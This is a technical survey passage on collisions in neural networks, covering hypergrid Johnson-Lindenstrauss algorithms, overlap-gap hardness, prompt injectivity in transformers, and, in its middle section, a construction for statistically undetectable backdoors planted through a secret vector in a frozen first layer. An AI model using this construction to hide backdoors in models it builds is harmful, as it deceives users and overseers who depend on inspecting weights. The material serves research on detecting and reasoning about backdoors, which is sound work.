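In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) study how small an efficient algorithm can make the residual for a random linear map. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear map to $m$ dimensions approximately preserves the lengths of all vectors in a set whose size is at most exponential in $m$. The hypergrid, which consists of all vectors of $n$ whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$, can be much larger than this limit, and the map can then shrink some of its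 vectors drastically.

Each hypergrid vector is the difference between two inputs with entries from 0 to $B$, so a vector that shrinks drastically is a near-collision. We can measure the shrinkage by the contraction factor

$$\frac{\|Wd\|}{\sqrt m\,\|d\|},$$

which is close to 1 for a typical vector. The table compares the factors, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Vector | Contraction factor |
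|---|---|
| Chosen without looking at $W$ | 1 |
| From KernelRound | $1/B$ |
| From Cool | $\sqrt{m/n}\,/B$ |
| Best in the hypergrid | $B^{-n/m}$ |

KernelRound takes a real vector in the null space of $W$, scales it to fit the hypergrid and rounds it. The rounded vector has length roughly $B\sqrt n$, so the rounding calculation above gives a relative error of about $1/B$. A larger input range reduces the relative error but not the residual.

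Cool is an online algorithm, which means that it reads $W$ one column at a time and fixes each entry of $d$ before seeing the next column. It adapts a method from discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly signs can balance a set of vectors. A simplified version shows where the extra factor of $\sqrt{m/n}$ comes from. Suppose that every entry has to be $+1$ or $-1$, and that we choose the sign that makes the running sum $s$ shorter. A new column $w$ changes $\|s\|^2$ by

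$$m - 2|s \cdot w| \approx m - 1.6\,\|s\|$$

on average. The sum therefore stops growing at a length of about $0.63m$, however many columns follow.

To get a long $d$ as well, we can use entries of $\pm B$ for most columns, which keeps the sum near $0.63Bm$. For the remaining columns, we halve the size of the entries in stages down to $\pm 1$. Each stage uses a few times $m$ columns and roughly halves the sum. The final residual is about $0.63m$, compared with $\sqrt{mn/12}$ for rounding. For a random linear layer with 150,528 inputs and 2,048 features, the residual would be about 1,300 with this method and 5,100 with rounding. With only 784 inputs and 256 features, the method wouldn't beat rounding.

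Neither algorithm comes close to the best vector. At a compression ratio of 3, the best contraction factor is about $B^{-3}$, while both algorithms only achieve about $B^{-1}$. Bogdanov and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better than Cool. They show that the problem has an overlap gap, a property of the set of solutions that often accompanies computational hardness, and use it to prove a lower bound, but only for online algorithms whose output has a predictable length.

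The other evidence is a reduction from lattice problems. An efficient algorithm that beat Cool by a large enough margin on random matrices could be used to solve lattice problems that researchers consider hard in the worst case. This argument covers every efficient algorithm, including gradient-based ones, but it leaves a wider range of contraction factors undecided than the overlap gap does. It also depends on an unproven assumption about lattices.

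### The overlap gap

Benedetti and colleagues studied overlap gaps in networks with an activation function and outputs of $+1$ or $-1$. The binary variables $x$ are weights in their 2025 paper and inputs in their 2026 paper, but the mathematics is the same, so we can treat $x$ as an input of $n$ signs that a layer maps to $m$ output signs $\varphi(Ax)$.

Finding a collision is different from finding a second preimage. In a second-preimage problem, we are given $x_0$ and must find a different $x$ with the same output, as in most gradient-based searches. In a collision problem, we may choose both inputs, so the task is at least as easy.

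The 2025 paper uses a square wave, an activation function that switches between $+1$ and $-1$ at regular intervals. If it switches very rapidly, the outputs for two different inputs behave like independent coin tosses, so the two inputs collide with probability $2^{-m}$. There are about $2^{2n}$ pairs in which the inputs agree in half of their entries, so we expect such collisions to exist as long as $m < 2n$. For slower waves, the paper's predictions agreed very closely with exhaustive searches on networks with up to 24 inputs.

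To define the overlap gap, let $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$ be two colliding pairs. Their overlap is

$$\frac{x_a \cdot x_b + y_a \cdot y_b}{2n}.$$

The overlap between two colliding pairs is 1 if the pairs are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The solutions have an overlap gap if there is a range of overlaps such that no set of $k$ colliding pairs has all of its mutual overlaps in that range. At least two of the pairs in any such set must then be closer together or further apart than the range allows.

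Such a gap blocks algorithms whose output changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly. If we gradually turn one random matrix into another, the output of such an algorithm drifts from one solution to an unrelated one. Because the output can't jump, its overlap with the original solution must pass through the forbidden values in between.

For a very rapid square wave and inputs that agree in half of their entries, the formula for the onset of the gap is

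$$\frac mn = \frac{2\log 2}{\log(1+k)}.$$

With $k = 5$, the gap begins at $m/n \approx 0.77$, well below 2, where collisions stop existing. As $k$ grows, the start of the gap moves closer to zero. The formula relies on an assumption about the most common arrangement of the pairs, and the researchers checked this assumption mathematically only for $k = 2$.

Gaps between solutions don't prove that a problem is hard, because Gaussian elimination easily solves systems of linear equations whose solutions are just as disconnected. Benedetti and colleagues therefore also tested two attacks.

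The simpler attack starts from a random input and flips a few signs. If we flip $t$ signs, each pre-activation changes by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t/n}$, and so does the chance that a given output changes. The expected number of collisions is then about

$$\binom nt\, e^{-a m \sqrt{t/n}},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant that depends on the wave. If $m$ is proportional to $n$, the exponential factor falls much faster than the number of candidates grows, so a large network almost certainly has no collision within a fixed number of flips of a typical input. A local search has nothing to find there, however cleverly it chooses the flips.

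The other attack uses approximate message passing to look for a collision far from the starting input. This method repeatedly updates an estimate of how likely each coordinate is to be $+1$. For one slower square wave, the attack stopped working at $m/n \approx 0.15$, although the estimate for the overlap gap with $k = 5$ was about 0.9. The result is consistent with hardness above 0.9, but it is weak evidence about whether the gap marks the true limit. The attack also fixed one of the two inputs at random, so its failure doesn't rule out an algorithm that chooses both.

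Pairs that agree in nearly all entries remain a weakness, because they exist at any fixed $m/n$ and the gap argument doesn't cover them. A proposed fix for hash functions is to encode the input with an error-correcting code first, which guarantees that any two distinct inputs to the network differ in many entries.

### Flat activation functions and online algorithms

As described earlier, collisions are easy to find if the activation function is constant above a threshold $\kappa$ and $\kappa$ is small enough. The algorithm chooses the signs so that every pre-activation exceeds $\kappa$ for both inputs. We can estimate how far this can go. Benedetti and colleagues give the entries of $A$ a variance of $1/n$ in their 2026 paper, so the average of the $m$ entries in a column has a typical size of $0.8/\sqrt{mn}$. If we choose each sign to make this average positive, $n$ columns raise the average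 pre-activation to about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

The algorithm has to raise the lowest pre-activations as well as the average. It gives a unit with pre-activation $s$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda s}$ for a suitable $\lambda > 0$, so the units with the lowest pre-activations have the most influence on the next sign. A final stage corrects the few that are still too low. The proof requires the two inputs to differ in only a small fraction of their entries, in addition to the limits on $\kappa$ and $m/n$ given earlier.

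To block this algorithm, the researchers gave each unit its own activation function, which switches sign at $K$ random thresholds between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, where $K$ is odd. Unlike the square wave, these functions aren't periodic. The researchers prove that collisions between clearly different inputs have an overlap gap if $\kappa$ is large compared with $\sqrt{n/m}$ and $K$ is large enough. The required $K$ may be very large, because the condition on it contains a factor of $2^k k^3$, and the $k$ in the proof grows in proportion to $n/m$.

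Every online algorithm provably fails, except with probability exponentially small in $m$. The proof compares runs of the same algorithm on $k$ matrices that share their first $t$ columns and have independent columns after that. An online algorithm makes the same first $t$ choices in every run. Randomising the signs of the remaining columns makes the later choices effectively unrelated. The overlap between any two of the resulting pairs is then about $t/n$, so we can choose $t$ to put it in the forbidden range.

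A version of the gap for matrices with shared columns shows that the $k$ runs almost never all succeed. But if one run succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ succeed with probability at least $p^k$, so $p$ must be tiny.

This proof depends on the algorithm never revising a choice. A gradient-based search uses the whole matrix at every step and can change any input at any time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to rounding a null-space vector or reducing a lattice. Benedetti and colleagues leave open lower bounds for message passing, algebraic, lattice-based and quantum algorithms, and they only conjecture that no efficient algorithm works when $m/n$ is close enough to 1.

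Even simpler activation functions aren't fully understood. If the output is the sign of the pre-activation, message passing appears to find second preimages for $m/n$ up to about 1.1, although this isn't proved. If the output is $+1$ when the pre-activation lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ and $-1$ otherwise, collisions are easy to find for small $\kappa$ and trivial for very large $\kappa$. In between, for example at $\kappa \approx 0.675$ and $m/n \approx 0.9$, researchers have neither an efficient algorithm nor a proof of hardness.

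### Text prompts

Text is discrete too, but the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens don't form a regular grid. A real-valued search usually ends between these vectors, and replacing each result with the nearest token can change the features much more than rounding a pixel does.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, exact collisions between prompts have probability zero. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final-token features is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts first differ at some position before the last, for example, we can make one attention head copy the token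 at that position into the final features.

Besides random initial weights, the theorem assumes a finite number of gradient descent steps, exact real arithmetic and analytic activation functions such as tanh or GELU. It doesn't cover weights deliberately chosen to cause a collision. For instance, if two tokens have identical vectors, swapping one for the other changes nothing. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer and points out that it doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision weight updates, both of which are common in practice.

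To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text, which gave about 5 billion pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final-token feature vectors was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last, all far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. von Strauss found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models but attributes it to feature vectors getting longer with depth, since the distances stayed roughly stable across layers after rescaling. The larger distances therefore don't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

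Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts whose features were closest to those of another prompt and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. For Gemma 3 1B, that is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary, so the count seems to cover only pairs that share everything except their last token. This is an exhaustive test of a narrow set, since the last token has a direct path to the features at its own position, while a difference earlier in the prompt can reach those features only through attention.

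### Why near-collisions between prompts must exist

No number of failed tests could show that near-collisions are absent, and a counting argument shows that they exist. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use an argument of this kind to limit how many sequences a transformer can produce. If all feature vectors have $m$ entries and length at most $R$, no more than

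$$\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

of them can be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Meyer and colleagues apply the bound to the vectors at every position of the prompt, because all of them can affect later output. For collisions at the final token, we only need the vector at that position.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If its final feature vector never has a length above 1,000, there are more 7,500-token prompts than vectors that can all be more than $10^{-6}$ apart. At least two of those prompts must then have feature vectors within $10^{-6}$ of each other, the threshold Nikolaou and colleagues used, even if no two prompts collide exactly. Raising the limit on the vector's length to a million changes little, because 10,000 tokens would then be enough and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000.

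Exact collisions must also exist in a computer. If the model stores each feature as a 16-bit number, there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible feature vectors, and there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than that. The theorem still holds because it assumes exact real numbers, so "injective" describes an idealised model and not the numbers a computer stores when prompts can be any length.

Some close pairs are easy to construct, although counting alone doesn't produce an example. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) considers a long prompt and the same prompt with its last token repeated. Attention takes weighted averages over the prompt, so one extra token among many can change the result very little. Under certain conditions, the final-token features of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The paper measures this effect in Gemma 7B and notes that the difference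 can fall below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The prompts differ by only one repeated token, but they show that a model can have different features for every prompt in theory and still be unable to distinguish some of them in practice.

Whether rounding merges two prompts depends on the margin, the smallest distance between the feature vectors of any two prompts in a set. Von Strauss proves that prompts stay distinct if each feature vector moves by less than half the margin, and that larger changes can merge the closest pair. Rounding each of $m$ features to the nearest multiple of a step size moves the vector by at most $\sqrt m/2$ times that step size, so no prompts merge if the step size is below the margin divided by $\sqrt m$. For the sampled prompts in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that limit is about $0.62/64 \approx 0.01$. In experiments on 100,000 texts, von Strauss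 found no collisions when rounding features to 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Rounding the weights has a different effect because the features can still take many values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. They say that rounding the weights more than doubled the smallest distances, but in their 4-bit results it did so for only one of the three models with distances reported both before and after rounding. For the other two, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 (Llama-3.1-8B) and from 1.136 to 1.748 (Mistral-7B). Since they didn't rescale the features, even a real increase could simply reflect longer vectors.

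### Gradients can still guide a search over tokens

Nikolaou and colleagues also used gradients to recover prompts from a model's features. Their algorithm, SIPIT, receives the features at every position of the prompt and works from left to right. The features at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT only has to find one token at a time. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first and runs the model to check whether each one matches. With GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 3,900 seconds. An existing gradient-based method that optimises the whole prompt at once recovered none of them in about 6,100 seconds.

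SIPIT succeeds because it splits one search over $|V|^{20}$ prompts, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, into 20 searches over at most $|V|$ tokens. A search for a collision at the final token can't be split this way, because there is only one vector to match and every token in the prompt can affect it. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering a prompt from that vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

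## Can a network contain collisions that only its maker can find?

It's hard to find a whole-number vector that a given matrix of random weights maps almost to zero, but easy to choose the vector first and build the matrix around it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov and colleagues use this difference to build a backdoor, a hidden property of a network that its maker can use but its users can't. The maker keeps a secret vector $z$, and the network gives $x$ and $x+z$ almost the same output for every input $x$. Users can read every weight but can't find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, provided that certain lattice problems are as hard as researchers believe.

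### Conditions on the network

The result covers networks of the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$ that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns of independent standard normal numbers, where $n$ is much larger than $m$. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The remaining layers, $g$, are bi-Lipschitz, so there are positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with
$$\alpha\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\|.$$
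3. The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition is reasonable. Random first layers are an established technique, other researchers have limited how much layers can stretch distances in order to make networks more robust, and image files already store whole numbers.

Together, though, the conditions exclude most networks in use. Training normally changes the first layer, which would change $Az$ and could spoil the backdoor. The bi-Lipschitz condition means no layer after the first can have fewer outputs than inputs. It also rules out ordinary ReLU, so Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant $c$ instead of replacing them with zero.

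### Choosing the secret before the matrix

The maker first picks each entry of $z$ at random from $+1$ and $-1$. If $a$ is an ordinary row of $n$ standard normal numbers, $a \cdot z$ is normally distributed with variance $n$, so its typical size is $\sqrt n$. The maker wants every row to satisfy

$$|a \cdot z| \le \kappa\sqrt n$$

for some tiny $\kappa$. Redrawing each row until it meets this limit would work, but it would take about $1/\kappa$ attempts per row. It is much faster to draw the value of $a \cdot z$ first. The maker draws a number $b$ from the normal distribution with variance $n$, restricted to the permitted interval, and then draws a row with $a \cdot z = b$. One way to do this is to draw an ordinary row $u$ and correct it:

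$$a = u - \frac{u \cdot z - b}{n}\,z.$$

For example, let $z = (1,-1,1,-1)$, $u = (0.9,-0.4,1.3,0.2)$ and $b = 0.004$. Then $u \cdot z = 2.4$, and the correction subtracts $0.599z$, which gives $a = (0.301, 0.199, 0.701, 0.799)$ and $a \cdot z = 0.004$. The correction shrinks as the number of inputs $n$ grows. It changes each entry by about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036 for 784 inputs, while the entries have a typical size of 1.

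An honest matrix, one that the maker draws without planting anything, may also have vectors like $z$. There are $2^n$ sign vectors, and each meets the limit for all $m$ rows with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$, so we expect at least one to do so if $\kappa$ is above roughly $1.25 \times 2^{-n/m}$. Bogdanov and colleagues set $\kappa$ to a constant times $2^{-n/m}$, just large enough for honest matrices to have such vectors. Honest networks that meet the conditions therefore also contain extremely close near-collisions, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

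### How close the planted matrix is to a random one

The planted matrix doesn't have exactly the same distribution as an honest one. The maker's procedure produces a given matrix with probability proportional to its honest probability times $N$, the number of suitable sign vectors it has. The two distributions are therefore close only if $N$ varies little from one honest matrix to another.

We can estimate this variation from pairs of sign vectors $x$ and $y$. Let $\rho = x \cdot y/n$. For small $\kappa$, the chance that both are suitable is at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$ times what it would be if the two events were independent. For random sign vectors, $\rho^2$ averages $1/n$, so this factor is typically about $1 + m/(2n)$. If $\kappa$ is well above the threshold, the standard deviation of $N$ is therefore about $\sqrt{m/(2n)}$ times its mean. Most of the variation comes from nearly perpendicular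 pairs, because there are so many of them.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two kinds of matrix is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest difference, over all tests, between the chance of flagging a planted matrix and the chance of flagging an honest one. The bound holds even for tests that read all the weights and have unlimited computing time. Since the rest of the training procedure is the same, the bound also holds for the finished networks. Any property of the network, such as an accuracy above 99%, is therefore almost as likely with the backdoor as without it.

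A simple test comes close to this limit. Planting almost removes each row's component along $z$, so the sum of the squares of all the weights falls from about $mn$ to about $mn - m$. For 784 inputs and 256 features, the drop is 256, compared with a standard deviation of about 634. Flagging matrices whose sum is below the midpoint catches about 58% of planted matrices and 42% of honest ones. For the earlier example of a colour image with 150,528 inputs and 2,048 features, the two rates differ by about 3 percentage points. "Undetectable" is therefore accurate in the limit as $n/m$ grows, but fairly loose at a compression ratio of 3.

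### How users would have to find a collision

The backdoor works for every $x$ because the first layer is linear:

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az.$$

Each of the $m$ entries of $Az$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, and the later layers can stretch $Az$ by a factor of at most $\beta$, so the outputs for $x$ and $x+z$ differ by at most $\beta\kappa\sqrt{mn}$. This bound holds for every input $x$, so $z$ works for every input, as a null-space vector does. But anyone can compute a real-valued null-space vector from the weights, while a whole-number vector like $z$ is hard to recover.

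The two inputs in these pairs may not differ in a way that matters to people. Adding $z$ changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which is practically invisible. The maker can add $30z$ instead to make the change visible, but the bound on the output gap then becomes 30 times as large.

To prove that users can't do as well, Bogdanov and colleagues show how an efficient collision finder could solve a lattice-like problem. Suppose that the finder takes a network and returns two different inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose outputs differ by at most $\delta_1$. Because $g$ can't shrink a distance to less than $\alpha$ times its original size,

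$$\|A(x_1 - x_2)\| \le \frac{\delta_1}{\alpha}.$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is a nonzero list of whole numbers of limited size, and $A$ maps it to a very short vector. We could therefore take any random matrix, train the later layers on top of it, give the network to the finder and subtract the two inputs it returns. This would solve the problem of finding short whole-number combinations, which is believed to be hard because of its connection to lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues say in their abstract that they assume the hardness of LWE (learning with errors), which also supports much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

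The finder receives a backdoored network, but the lattice assumption is about honest random matrices. A small total variation distance between the two distributions doesn't rule out a finder that works only on backdoored networks. If the distance were 3%, a finder could in principle succeed on 1% of backdoored networks and on no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also bound the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of how different two distributions are. A finder that succeeds on backdoored networks with probability $p$ must then succeed on honest ones with probability at least about $p^2$. If $p$ isn't negligible, neither is $p^2$, which would contradict the assumption.

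### How strong the backdoor is

The strength of the backdoor is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ is the largest output gap that the maker's pairs can have, and users provably can't find pairs with a gap as small as $\delta_1$ in a reasonable time. A strength above 1 means that the maker can find pairs with smaller gaps than users can. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier undetectable backdoor, for sensitivity-based adversarial examples, that didn't meet this standard because people without the backdoor could find stronger examples than it provided.

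Leaving out constants, the argument above gives

$$\delta_0 \approx \frac{\beta\sqrt{mn}}{2^{n/m}}, \qquad \delta_1 \approx \frac{\alpha}{m^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number. In the paper's theorem, both gaps are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. For a network with $K$ layers, leaky ReLU and later weight matrices whose condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) is at most $\gamma$, the strength is at least about

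$$\frac{c^K\,2^{n/m}}{\gamma^{K-1}\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The compression ratio $n/m$ has by far the largest effect because it is in the exponent. Depth weakens the bound because each layer may shrink some distances by a factor of $c$ and stretch others by up to $\gamma$ times as much as it shrinks the rest. With the common setting $c = 0.01$, every layer divides the guaranteed strength by 100, which cancels the gain from raising the compression ratio by about 6.6.

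For the colour image with 2,048 features, the compression ratio is 73.5, and the bound before accounting for depth is about $8 \times 10^{17}$, ignoring constants and the $m^\varepsilon$ term. If all later matrices have condition number 1, the bound falls to about 80 at the eighth layer and below 1 at the ninth. If they have condition number 2, it falls below 1 at the eighth layer. These are worst-case estimates, and the true strength may be much greater.

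More compression allows much deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues give an example with $m = \sqrt n$ and $K = n^{1/4}$, where the strength still grows exponentially with $m$. For our image size, that would mean about 388 features and 20 layers. With condition numbers of 1, the bound would be about $10^{73}$.

### The clothing demonstration

To check that a network can meet these conditions and still learn something useful, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. Its frozen first layer reduced each image's 784 pixels to 256 features. The later layers used leaky ReLU with $c = 0.01$, and the training loss included a penalty that kept the columns of their weight matrices close to perpendicular and of equal length.

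The network produced embeddings instead of class labels because reducing the features to ten class scores would have required a compressing layer. A separate linear classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy on test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network that meets the conditions can therefore learn something useful, at least on an easy dataset.

The paper shows an ankle boot before and after adding a scaled-up $z$. The two pictures visibly differ, but their embeddings are much closer than those of the original and another randomly chosen ankle boot. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, depending on the settings, they can make the distance between the embeddings orders of magnitude smaller than for other pairs in the same category.

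However, the demonstration can't have both such a strong backdoor and the statistical guarantee. With a compression ratio of about 3, honest matrices are expected to have suitable sign vectors only if $\kappa$ is at least about 0.15. At that value, $\|Az\|$ is about 39, which is only about 12 times smaller than for a typical vector of the same length as $z$, 28. Changing a single pixel by one level moves the features by only about 16, so by the paper's definition a user could easily find a closer pair than the maker's. A much smaller $\kappa$ makes the backdoor stronger, but the planted matrix then has a suitable sign vector that an honest matrix almost certainly wouldn't have.

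### Tests against collision-finding algorithms

Bogdanov and colleagues also compared the planted vector with the results of three algorithms on a single linear layer with 100 inputs. One algorithm picks the shortest column of $A$, which amounts to changing one input by 1. The other two are Cool and KernelRound, described in the previous section, and their results are the best of 100 runs. The search allowed only the entries $-1$, 0 and 1. Smaller numbers are better.

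| Inputs | Features | Planted vector | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 20 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The paper labels these numbers $\|Az\|$, but they appear to be $\|Az\|$ divided by $\sqrt n\,\|z\|$. With 10 features, the shortest of 100 random columns is typically about 1.5 long, and dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives 0.15, close to the 0.14 in the table. On this scale, the best algorithm's result is 200 to 400 million times as large as the planted one.

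That's an enormous advantage, but the experiment used a $\kappa$ of about $10^{-9}$. An honest matrix with 100 inputs and 10 features has a sign vector this good with probability below $10^{-60}$. Given enough time, a user could therefore detect the backdoor by trying every sign vector. The proof that users can't find collisions also doesn't apply, because it requires the planted and honest matrices to be statistically close.

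If we instead set $\kappa$ to the smallest value at which honest matrices are expected to have a suitable vector, the planted results would be about 0.0002 with 10 features and 0.04 with 30. The maker would still beat Cool, but only by factors of roughly 130 and 3. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover very small values of $\kappa$. They consider it plausible that no efficient test could detect the planting even then, but leave the question open.

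A planted vector that is too good may be easier to find, because it becomes by far the shortest vector in the corresponding lattice. Bogdanov and colleagues tested this by running the LLL algorithm on matrices with up to 50 inputs and about 3.3 inputs per feature. LLL failed to find the planted vector when $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, which is $10^{-5}$ for $m = 15$ features. Beyond 50 inputs, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail whatever the value of $\kappa$.

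This is weak evidence of security. Rounding errors depend on the implementation, and higher-precision arithmetic can reduce them. The experiments didn't include BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL that cryptographers routinely use to attack lattice problems, and cryptographers consider a 100-dimensional lattice small. All the tests used one layer, so they don't show how hard it is to find collisions in a deep network of this kind.

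### Where the hardness disappears

If the inputs can be real numbers, users don't need the secret to find collisions. They can project any input change onto the null space of $A$, as described earlier, to get a vector $v$. The inputs $x$ and $x+v$ then collide exactly, which is better than the maker's near-collision. Limiting the size of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because users can make $v$ shorter.

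Requiring whole numbers without limiting their size doesn't make the problem hard either. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that we could then scale up a null-space vector until its entries are whole numbers. This works exactly for weights stored in a computer. They are fractions, so we can find a null-space vector of fractions and multiply it by a common denominator. The resulting entries may be extremely large. The problem is hard only when the entries must be whole numbers within a limited range.

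If a layer after the first compresses its input, it can map two different sets of activations to the same features. Then $\alpha$ is zero and the reduction no longer works, because a user might find a pair that $A$ keeps far apart but the later layer merges. The maker's pairs still nearly collide, since this depends only on the upper bound $\beta$. So the backdoor still works, but there is no longer a proof that users can't find collisions too. The same is true if we replace leaky ReLU with ordinary ReLU, or add a layer of ten class scores to the clothing network.

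Collisions may still be hard to find in these cases. A user has to find whole-number inputs that produce the right activations, which may be hard for other reasons. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to compressing matrices that aren't Gaussian, but they haven't proved it.

### Using the secret to prove where a model came from

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for the same construction. If someone disputes who trained a network, the maker can reveal $z$. Anyone can then run the network on $z$ and on the zero vector, without access to the weights, and check that the outputs are extremely close. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else could have produced a vector that passes this test.

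Revealing $z$ lets other people copy it, so this proof works only once. The maker could make it reusable with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that someone knows a secret without disclosing it. These proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

The theorem rules out forging such a proof, but someone can still remove the evidence. Suppose a person copies the clothing network and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every weight in the first layer. However small $Az$ was before, its length is then about $0.05\sqrt{mn} \approx 22$, more than the change from altering a single pixel by one level. The secret vector would no longer stand out, and a user worried about a backdoor could disable it in the same way without detecting it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the noise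 reduces accuracy, which the experiments didn't measure.

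## What does a found collision, or a failed search, show?

In the tests with planted vectors, the algorithms found pairs far worse than the best one, and someone who didn't know the planted vectors could easily have concluded that no better pair existed. A successful search can also mislead, because a small residual may be normal for the network, come from rounding, or grow when we save the image.

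### How close is close?

Suppose that a network has 100 features, and that each varies across ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of 0.001. A search with tolerance $\delta = 0.02$ finds two inputs whose features are 0.01 apart. This sounds impressive, but the typical distance between the features of two unrelated inputs is only

$$\sqrt{100 \times 2} \times 0.001 \approx 0.014,$$

so most ordinary pairs would also pass. The residual is small because all the features are small. We could multiply every feature by 1,000 and divide the next layer's weights by 1,000. The network's final output would stay the same, but the residual would be 10.

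Dividing the residual by the typical distance gives 0.7, which no longer depends on the scale. But we also need to know how much the distances vary between pairs. If the 100 features are independent and normally distributed, only about 1 in 140,000 unrelated pairs is as close as 0.01. If they all rise and fall together, about half of all pairs are. Features in trained networks usually lie in between, so it's best to measure many ordinary pairs and report the fraction that are at least as close as the pair we found.

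Dividing the distance by the length of the reference input's feature vector can be misleading. If every feature in the example averages 1 instead of 0, the feature vectors have length 10, and two unrelated inputs have a relative distance of only 0.0014. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature vector and its double are perfectly correlated. Feather and colleagues therefore required good scores on two kinds of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 0 decibels when the features are doubled and 40 decibels when the relative distance is 0.01.

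We should also report the distance between the inputs and the ratio of the two distances. Bogdanov and colleagues define their backdoor by the distance between the outputs alone, but mention the ratio as an alternative. For whole-number inputs between $-B$ and $B$, they find that using the ratio changes the backdoor's strength by at most a factor of about $B\sqrt n$, because distinct inputs are between 1 and $2B\sqrt n$ apart.

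With real inputs, the ratio is useful only if we also set a minimum distance. In the circle example, a tangent step of length $h$ changes the feature by $h^2$, so the ratio is $h$. By this measure, a step of 0.001 is a thousand times better than a step of 1, although nobody would notice the difference between the endpoints of the shorter step.

For text, von Strauss divides the feature distance by the number of positions where two prompts have different tokens. The lowest ratios shrank as the prompts got longer, so ordinary pairs of short prompts are a poor baseline for a near-collision between long ones.

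### Precision and permitted inputs

Low precision can make a near-collision look exact. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.0625 apart, so the feature values 100.01 and 100.02 both become 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference of 0.01 reappears. The 16-bit program can't separate the two inputs, but the function defined by its weights can, so anyone reporting a collision should state whether it is in the program or the function.

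If the claim is about image files, the pair must also still collide after being saved and reloaded. *DMS* (2024), one of several works on adversarial examples that deal with this problem, notes that a program may round pixel values to the nearest whole number, round them up or cut off the decimals. Cutting off the decimals gives a mean squared error of $\tfrac13$ per pixel value, compared with $\tfrac1{12}$ for rounding to the nearest, so the error vector is twice as long. To reduce the damage, *DMS* uses the gradient to decide how to round.

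*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) instead rounds first, then repairs the image by changing one pixel value at a time. It counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, and the repair never failed. But those attacks only had to produce a wrong label, whereas a collision has to match every feature. Changing one input at a time usually stalls well before every feature matches, as it did with the random linear layer.

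To run the test, we save both inputs, reload them, apply the network's usual preprocessing and measure both distances again. If a collision between real-valued inputs fails this test, it still holds for the function $f$, but not for the saved files.

### What the controls rule out

Comparing the found pair with **random pairs** of inputs shows whether its features are unusually close. If the two inputs belong to the same class, the random pairs should too, because a classifier's features are often similar within a class. Moving $x_0$ in random directions by the same distance as the search did also helps. If these random changes leave the features just as close, the network is insensitive at that distance and the search has found nothing special.

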